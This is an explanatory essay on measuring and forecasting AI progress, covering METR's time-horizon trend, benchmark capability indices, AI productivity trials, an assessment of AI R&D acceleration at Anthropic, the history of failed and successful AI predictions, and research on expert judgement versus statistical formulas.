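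Doublings of METR's time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results more accurately than METR's did. They did not dispute the exponential growth itself.

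These numbers also mostly cover software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful.

### Putting many tests on one scale

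A single test can compare only models of roughly similar ability. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's far newer models, o1 and o3, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and easier test.

A capability index gets around this by using models that have taken more than one test as links. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Their formula for the score a model should get on a test is:

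score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should get 50%.

Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy test and a new model gets 50% on a hard one. Their scores can't be compared directly, because neither has taken the other's test. But a third model has taken both, and got 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Let a be 1 for both tests, and let the easy test's difficulty be 0. The old model's capability is then also 0, since it got 50%. The third model's score of 88% on the easy test gives it a capability of about 2. A model with a capability of 2 gets 12% on a test with a difficulty of 4, so the hard test's difficulty is about 4. The new model's capability is also about 4, since it got 50% on that test.

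Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer because it provided too few links. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

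GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. This growth followed a straight line, which the fitting didn't assume because it didn't use dates.

A capability score of 2.65 is hard to interpret by itself, so Ho and colleagues compared their results with METR's time horizons. A model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). By their conversion, a capability gain of 0.55 a year corresponds to time horizons doubling about every four months. Two organisations using different methods arrived at similar rates, which is fairly good evidence that neither rate comes from a quirk of one set of tasks, though coding tests contribute to both.

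Epoch AI uses the same method for its published index, with a different scale. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI has calculated an internal version and found growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024.

The main weakness of a capability index is its assumption that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a benchmark that involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index both fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

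### People misjudge the present too

Even people who use AI every day may misjudge how much it helps them, so people need measurements to understand the present as well as to predict the future. METR tested this in a 2025 randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

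The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before the trial, they expected AI to shorten their work time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. METR studied a small group of developers working with early-2025 tools on code they knew unusually well. It began a follow-up trial later that year and reported in February 2026 that the returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Many developers had also become unwilling to do tasks without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so the trial likely understated the benefit.

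One way around this problem is to compare two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task and shows only how much better one AI was than another, but it suggests that the 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about current models.

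The developers' mistake about their own productivity may be the more lasting result. They knew the subject and had just finished the work, yet they wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. Their error shows that daily experience isn't enough to settle whether AI saves time, although it doesn't prove that users of today's much better tools also overestimate the benefit.

### Twelve times faster, or twice

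AI companies want to know how much AI is speeding up their research, and so does anyone worried that AI might soon improve itself with little human help. Until recently, outsiders had little information beyond what the companies and their staff said. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

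METR then gained access to better evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

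Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

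In the polls, employees estimated how much faster they get through their own work, while the index measures how fast the company's models improve. The gap between the two therefore doesn't show that employees overestimated their speed by a factor of six. Suppose AI makes half of the research process 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 50 days plus about 4, so it would go only 1.85 times as fast, even though every employee could truthfully report a speed-up of 12.

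The gap could also have other causes. An engineer who writes 12 times as much code may be writing a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so a company can do research faster and still not improve its models faster. Wiblin points out that Anthropic's research staff had already grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. Some of the gap may also be overestimation, as in the 2025 trial, but we can't tell how much from the two numbers alone.

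METR's finding also surprised some people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When Wiblin looked at the same index in July, he saw a jump with the model Claude Mythos, followed by two months at the old rate. He thought the jump was probably due to Anthropic training a much bigger model. He expected a similar jump every year or two, whenever a company trained a new biggest model, with a return to the old rate in between. He added that a faster rate in Anthropic's next release would be a big deal. Four months later, METR had data from newer models that pointed to a lasting acceleration.

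If the rate of progress doubles at one company, that doesn't mean it has doubled everywhere. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only about 17% above Epoch's 14, though the two figures cover different periods and sets of models, so they are not a clean before-and-after comparison. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

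### A measurement that outsiders can't repeat

METR's assessment is a seriously flawed example of measurement because hardly anyone else can check it. METR wrote about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing information, which they did.

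Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it doesn't help outsiders check METR's calculations.

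METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own researchers disagreed about it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Its central conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR labels this conclusion subjective and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. For a reader outside the company, this is closer to an expert opinion than to an indicator, though the experts had seen unusually good data.

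It is still better than having only the company's account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. Readers of the public version alone could not have known that.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can run their own tests to check the scores. The cause of the acceleration will be harder to confirm. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and testing a finished model can't show how much of the development work another model did.

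## What seventy years of AI predictions show

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Some of their predictions were as bad as their reputation, but others were more careful than the versions people now repeat, and several experts expected progress to be slower than it was. People who prefer measurements to expert dates often cite this history, arguing that the predicted dates keep passing.

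### Predictions that were too early

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", which included using language, forming abstractions and self-improvement. This is more modest than the forecast Armstrong (2012) described in a conference talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, where he said the founders had more or less predicted AGI from a few months' work in 1956. The founders didn't say what would count as a significant advance, so nobody can score their forecast. McCarthy was still disappointed, and according to Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions back to the original texts, he blamed the result on AI being harder than they had thought.

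In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell in 1958, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired in the same period. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the passage, including Simon's reasons. Computers were already designing small electric motors, playing a fair game of checkers, and composing music.

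A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the talk. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That verdict is generous, since he was right that a computer would win but his date was thirty years too early.

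Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", a line usually dated to 1965, when it reappeared in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon expected this because of comparative advantage. People could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary because her own time is worth more in the operating theatre. Simon did predict that machines would be able to do all human work by about 1980, and he was wrong.

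Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The problem had clearly not been substantially solved by the 1990s, a generation later.

An even more famous prediction attributed to Minsky is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. Darrach's article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser couldn't establish what Minsky believed in 1970, so the quotation shouldn't count as a failed forecast.

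Between 1962 and 1970, the statistician I. J. Good pushed his predicted date back by sixteen years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

More recently, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was closer to the truth about AI's ability than about how hospitals would use it. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but that is only part of a radiologist's job.

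### Predictions that were too late

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Armstrong summarises it as claiming that AI had nearly reached its limit, and counts it as a failure alongside Dartmouth. But Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

Both assessments are reasonable, because Dreyfus was careless with words. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed the way researchers then favoured. He argued, for example, that computers couldn't cope with ambiguity. Today's language models are digital computer programs that routinely handle ambiguous sentences, so the literal claim is false. Armstrong considers the claim reasonable and true if "using 1965 AI approaches" is added. *AI prediction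 case study 2* concludes that computer scientists should have taken Dreyfus more seriously, but warns that outsiders who make such predictions are usually wrong.

Chess produced clearer mistakes. In 1968 David Levy, a strong player, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. During those years he made much stronger predictions. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him as writing that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". He also doubted that a program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000.

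In January 1988 a journalist asked world champion Garry Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way". Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) report in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that their machine, Deep Thought, did so ten months later. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Kasparov himself in May 1997. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admits that he had expected Kasparov to win easily.

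Experts then made a similar mistake about Go, a board game with far more possible positions. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that machines might need another ten years to beat the best players. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), published that December, humans still had "some breathing room at Go". Fifteen months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

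### A study of 95 predictions

Anecdotes can't settle whether experts are good at predicting when AGI will arrive, so Armstrong and Sotala turned to a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They started with 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. If someone gave a range, he took its midpoint, and if someone gave a year with even odds, he took that year. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether thirty years was a limit or a best guess. He called the process somewhat subjective and published the data so that others could try it. The 95 predictions include his own from 2007, which put AI in 2207.

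Armstrong and Sotala drew several conclusions:

- Predictors disagreed enormously. Gaps of fifty years between one prediction and another were common.
- About a third of predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whenever the predictor was writing.
- Experts and non-experts made similar predictions. The share in the 16-to-25-year range was 21 of 62 for experts and 13 of 33 for non-experts.
- The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, which suggested that newer ones might fail too.
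- People did not tend to predict AI for the end of their own lives, as a popular joke has it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The most damaging result was that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. If AI researchers and journalists give about the same dates, the researchers' knowledge doesn't seem to improve their forecasts.

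### The wrong column

In 2016 Katja Grace reported on the AI Impacts blog that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake. The published data had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but no column that sorted people into experts and non-experts. Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" and 33 weren't, matching the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had used the wrong column.

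"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons therefore went into the non-expert group, including the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Brad Darrach, the journalist with the doubtful Minsky quotation, counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good appeared in both groups because they explained some of their predictions and not others.

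The comparison therefore can't show whether experts do better than laypeople. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, using AI Impacts' classification of people by what they worked on:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

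The groups no longer look alike, although some contain very few people. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a version cleaned of duplicates and survey summaries, shows a similar split. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This gap might only mean that people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it, and it doesn't show that either group is accurate.

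The wide disagreement remains after the correction, because it never depended on who was an expert. The finding about lifespans also holds, since a person's age had almost no correlation in the cleaned data with how far away they predicted AI was.

The cluster around twenty years survives in a weaker form. Armstrong still saw it in every group except "everyone else", but he was now counting a wider range, and only 27% of the AI researchers outside the AGI group fell inside it. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the even-odds date about twenty years away until it arrives, so a receding date alone doesn't prove bad thinking. A forecaster who learns nothing new in twenty years of research may still deserve criticism.

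### Why lists of failures mislead

Until AGI arrives, a prediction of its date can be shown wrong only if it was too early. We know that a prediction of 1980 was wrong, for example, but can't yet tell whether 2100 is too late. Any list of failed AGI predictions will therefore contain only ones that were too early, even if just as many people are predicting dates that are too late. Late predictions can be counted only after the event has happened, as it has for chess and Go.

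This also undermines Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between failed predictions and all predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates the problem with an imaginary example similar to this one. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people each predicted AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2012, six of these twelve predictions have failed. Three were 10-year predictions, two were 20-year predictions and one was a 30-year prediction. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though people made the same three predictions each time.

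If failed predictions look just like all predictions, forecasters' habits probably did change. But AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 more directly and found them similar, which is some evidence against the newer ones. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All of them put AI less than 30 years away, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the rest.

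Those six were also a poor guide to what researchers thought. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Most were probably still too early, since the 50 years ended in 2022, but the typical answer was far more cautious than that of Minsky, whom people remember because he was so confident.

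The same problem affects the collection of 95 predictions. About 70% of the cleaned version comes from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a set of interviews by one blogger. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so a different search might have produced a different pattern.

Some lists of failed AI predictions include ones that came true. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in one such anonymous online list, covers his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. The entry records that this happened in 1997 but classes the forecast as incorrect because Kurzweil's other predictions, about speech and translation, came true late.

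Some of the failed predictions were based on measurements, which is a further problem for critics of expert dates. The cleaned collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the growth in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Moravec's calculation gave a date of about 2010. Computing power kept growing much as he had expected, but no machine could think like a person by then.

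Armstrong and Sotala explain this kind of failure by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is work that enough people and money will eventually finish, and its pace is fairly predictable. Insight is a new idea, and nobody knows when one will come. Their 2012 example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that had gone unproved for a century and a half. Faster chips come from grind, but Moravec's date also assumed that the software wouldn't have to wait for an insight. His failure counts against extrapolation as much as Minsky's counts against expert judgement.

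### Testing both methods on chess

Testing both methods on a problem that somebody has since solved would be fairer. An audience member suggested this to Armstrong after his 2012 talk. Armstrong thought it was a very good idea, but he had no database for another field.

Chess is well suited to measuring progress because its rating system is based on results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. In 1986 David Levy plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached world-champion level in 1994.

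Three years later, 43 computer scientists and strong players at a computer chess championship in Edmonton predicted when a program could defeat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion, gives the results from a book that Levy co-wrote. The median answer was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never".

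Deep Blue won its match in 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. But one short match doesn't prove that it was the better player, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out. The highest machine rating on a Swedish list passed the highest human rating only in 2006. The choice between these two events changes which forecast looks best:

| Forecast | Predicted year | Compared with the 1997 match | Compared with the 2006 ratings |
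|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's rating trend (1986) | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Median of the 43 (1989) | about 2000 | 3 years late | 6 years early |
| Mean of the 43 (1989) | 2005 | 8 years late | 1 year early |
| Levy's personal guess (1989) | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |

The match is the better test for the 43, because they were asked about defeating the champion. The 2006 date is also probably too late for the best machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that the Swedish list tests programs on standard hardware, while Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with special chips. Levy (1997) concluded after the match that Deep Blue was one of the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand.

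The trend and the median expert forecast were equally accurate when judged by the match, although the trend was projected eleven years ahead and the experts were forecasting only eight. The trend was much more accurate than most individual guesses could be expected to be, since those ranged from 1994 to never. Levy guessed 2014 even though he had a graph that pointed to 1994.

One expert's forecast also got worse as he learned more. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, gave 2000 as his date in the survey, but by 1993 he had moved it to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years trying to teach his program when an isolated passed pawn (a pawn with a clear path forward but no neighbours to protect it) is a strength and when it is a weakness. He knew how hard this was, and concluded that machines would have to solve it before they could beat Kasparov. Deep Blue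 beat Kasparov in 1997. One of the main reasons to ask insiders is that they know the obstacles, but they can easily mistake a problem in their own approach for one that everyone has to solve.

Extrapolating from search speed would have given a worse date. Hsu and colleagues expected a new version of Deep Thought, about a thousand times faster, in 1992, and thought the speed alone might make it stronger than any human. Programs had been gaining about 200 rating points for each extra half-move they looked ahead, and each half-move meant examining about six times as many positions. A thousandfold increase in speed would therefore add nearly four half-moves, or almost 800 points. That would raise Deep Thought's rating from 2,552 to more than 3,300, far above Kasparov's.

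Each doubling of speed probably added fewer rating points at that level. Robinson (1995) estimated about 40 points for ratings above 2,500, which would make a thousandfold increase worth only 400. More importantly, the machine wasn't ready in 1992. Deep Blue won in 1997 while examining 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the promised speed. Simon and Munakata, in their part of the article by Seirawan and colleagues, attribute most of its improvement in the final year to better chess knowledge, since its speed had only doubled. Ratings are based on game results, so they reflect both speed and knowledge.

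*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes from five case studies that models do better than expert judgement. Chess modestly supports that view, but its trend was unusually easy to extrapolate because programs and people were rated on the same scale and the champion's rating was a known target. Simon had none of these advantages in 1957, when chess programs were too new to have a trend, and nobody forecasting AGI has an equally good scale now.

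## What research on expert judgement says about such forecasts

In computer chess, forecasts from experts and from a trend line could be checked once the predicted event happened. AGI forecasts cannot be checked this way yet, so the evidence on how far to trust an expert's date has to come from other fields. Psychologists have studied expert judgement since the 1950s. Some professionals with long experience are remarkably accurate while others are no better than beginners, depending largely on the task.

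### Where experience turns into skill

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different professions. One group had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the other had concentrated on fields like physics, where the subject matter doesn't change. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts showed skill, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly despite years of experience.

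Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters who used it well. They expected to argue when they started working together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

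Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found clues that weren't yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. An expert who can't explain a judgement may therefore still be right, but these nurses had seen many sick babies and had learned within days which of their hunches were correct.

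As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each one and could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to their skill.

Skill in one task also may not carry over to another in the same job. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, because they are good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal. They warn that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements can become overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, rare and ambiguous.

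AI researchers who train models learn within days or weeks whether an idea worked, and may become very good at guessing which experiment to run next, but nobody has had any practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, though some studies choose experts by credentials or reputation instead. Surveys of AI researchers have to choose people this way too, and a list of publications doesn't show whether someone who is good at AI research is also good at forecasting AGI.

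### Dates and indicators on Shanteau's list

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with Shanteau's list and found only one feature clearly in the forecasters' favour, which is that everyone expects some errors. The same features look better for someone predicting the longest time horizon METR will report next year.

| Feature that helps experts | Date for AGI | Next year's longest time horizon |
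|---|---|---|
| The subject stays still | No | No, since models and tests keep changing |
| It concerns things, not behaviour | Partly, since it depends on companies and governments | Partly, but over a shorter period |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | No, definitions differ | Mostly, since METR publishes its method |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Unknown | So far, roughly |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
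| The task repeats | No | Yes |
| Feedback is available | Not before AGI arrives | Within a year |
| Objective analysis is possible | In part | Yes |
| The problem splits into parts | In part | In part |
| Decision aids are common | A few models exist | Published data and trend lines |

The biggest differences are in repetition and feedback, but these advantages apply only to forecasts of the indicator itself. Someone who extends METR's trend to predict AGI in 2029 must also decide how long a time horizon counts as AGI. That decision belongs in the middle column of the table, because nobody has made it before and found out whether they were right.

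One can reasonably object to applying this research to AGI at all, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a researcher who spends a month building a model of AI progress isn't relying on intuition alone. Armstrong and Sotala similarly argue that experts should do better if they break the problem up, practise on related questions that can be settled sooner, or build a model and check parts of it against data. Some of the AI forecasters in their collection had done this, but a surprisingly large number hadn't.

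People who lack the skill to answer a question still produce an answer, and irrelevant details can affect it. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another is asked the same about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. The first group's estimates can be expected to be as much as $35,000 higher, because the larger number brings expensive cars to mind. The dates AI researchers give in surveys also move by decades with the wording of the question. The cause may be different, but people who know the answer from experience don't behave this way.

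### When feedback misleads

Experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease.

Forecasts about AI can be self-fulfilling. If the head of an AI company predicts a breakthrough, raises billions because of that prediction and uses the money to achieve the breakthrough, the correct prediction is only weak evidence of foresight.

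Forecasts may also get worse when people know that nobody will check them soon. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity and had them discuss their reasons for four months. Neither group changed the other's mind much. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

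Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their existing views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. That is plausible, but the pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who expects very powerful AI in the 2040s, and thinks it will be dangerous, should give a low risk for the next few years and a high one for the century. This reasoning does not explain the overestimates of other people's forecasts as easily. These were also forecasts of catastrophe rather than of AGI's arrival, so they show only how long-range forecasts in general might go wrong.

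### Political experts and newspaper readers

In the best-known test of long-range expert forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked highly educated and experienced specialists to forecast strategic and economic events. He published the results in 2005, about fifteen years after he started. The specialists were no more accurate at long-term political forecasts than people who had no training but read the newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complicated. They argue that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

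This comparison doesn't show that such forecasting is impossible. If experts and newspaper readers do equally well, the experts' knowledge didn't help them, but another method might have. Kahneman and Klein themselves say that a formula can sometimes beat chance where people can't, by finding weak patterns and applying them consistently.

AGI's arrival depends partly on politics, since a government could halt the training of large models or fund it heavily. It also depends on engineering, where some quantities have changed at a fairly steady rate for years. Tetlock's result therefore gives more reason to doubt a forecast of what governments will do about AI in 2040 than a forecast of how much computing power a company will have in 2028.

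Tournaments can test forecasters more fairly, because everyone answers the same questions and gets a score. They come closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, at least for questions that settle within a year or two, and most superforecasters earned their reputation on such questions. That skill probably helps with AGI, since habits such as looking up how often similar events have happened are useful however far ahead the forecast looks. But superforecasters have had little chance to learn from feedback on forecasts as distant as the 2040s.

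There is little evidence on how well anyone forecasts ten or more years ahead. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments on the subject cite a few past forecasts that look brilliant or a few that look silly, depending on the writer's opinion. A proper test would compare several methods on many long-range questions and would take decades.

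### When a formula beats the expert

Psychologists have much better evidence on whether simple formulas can replace expert judgement. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, had predicted outcomes such as academic success, violence and whether a patient would relapse. The formulas used only some of the information the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

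A much larger review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mainly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 of them and the experts in 8. In the other 65, nearly half, the experts did about as well as the formulas, so the result was less one-sided than people often remember. The formulas were often wrong too, but less often than the experts.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed one reason for the formulas' success. He gave 29 clinicians patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula from the weight that person seemed to give each scale. On a new set of patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

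A formula copied from a clinician contains no extra knowledge. It does better than the clinician because it gives the same answer to the same case every time, while a person may be tired, or distracted by the previous patient. If the clinician's method has a typical error of 3 points and inconsistency adds an independent error of 4, the clinician's typical error is √(3² + 4²), or 5. The formula keeps the method without the inconsistency, so its typical error is 3.

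These studies apply only in part to AGI, though critics of expert dates sometimes cite them as if they settled the matter. A formula that predicts students' grades gets its weights from former students whose grades are known. Nobody can fit such a formula for the arrival of AGI, because there are no past arrivals to fit it to. METR's trend has many data points, but they measure how capable particular models were, and none comes from a time when AGI arrived.

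Kahneman and Klein say that a formula's makers should be confident that they have the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, and a set of similar cases. The formula should also be worth the expense, and conditions should be unlikely to change so much that it becomes obsolete. An AGI formula would be cheap compared with the decisions that depend on it, but it meets the other requirements poorly. People disagree about the variables and the definition of AGI, there are no earlier cases, and conditions change so quickly that METR's doubling time has roughly halved.

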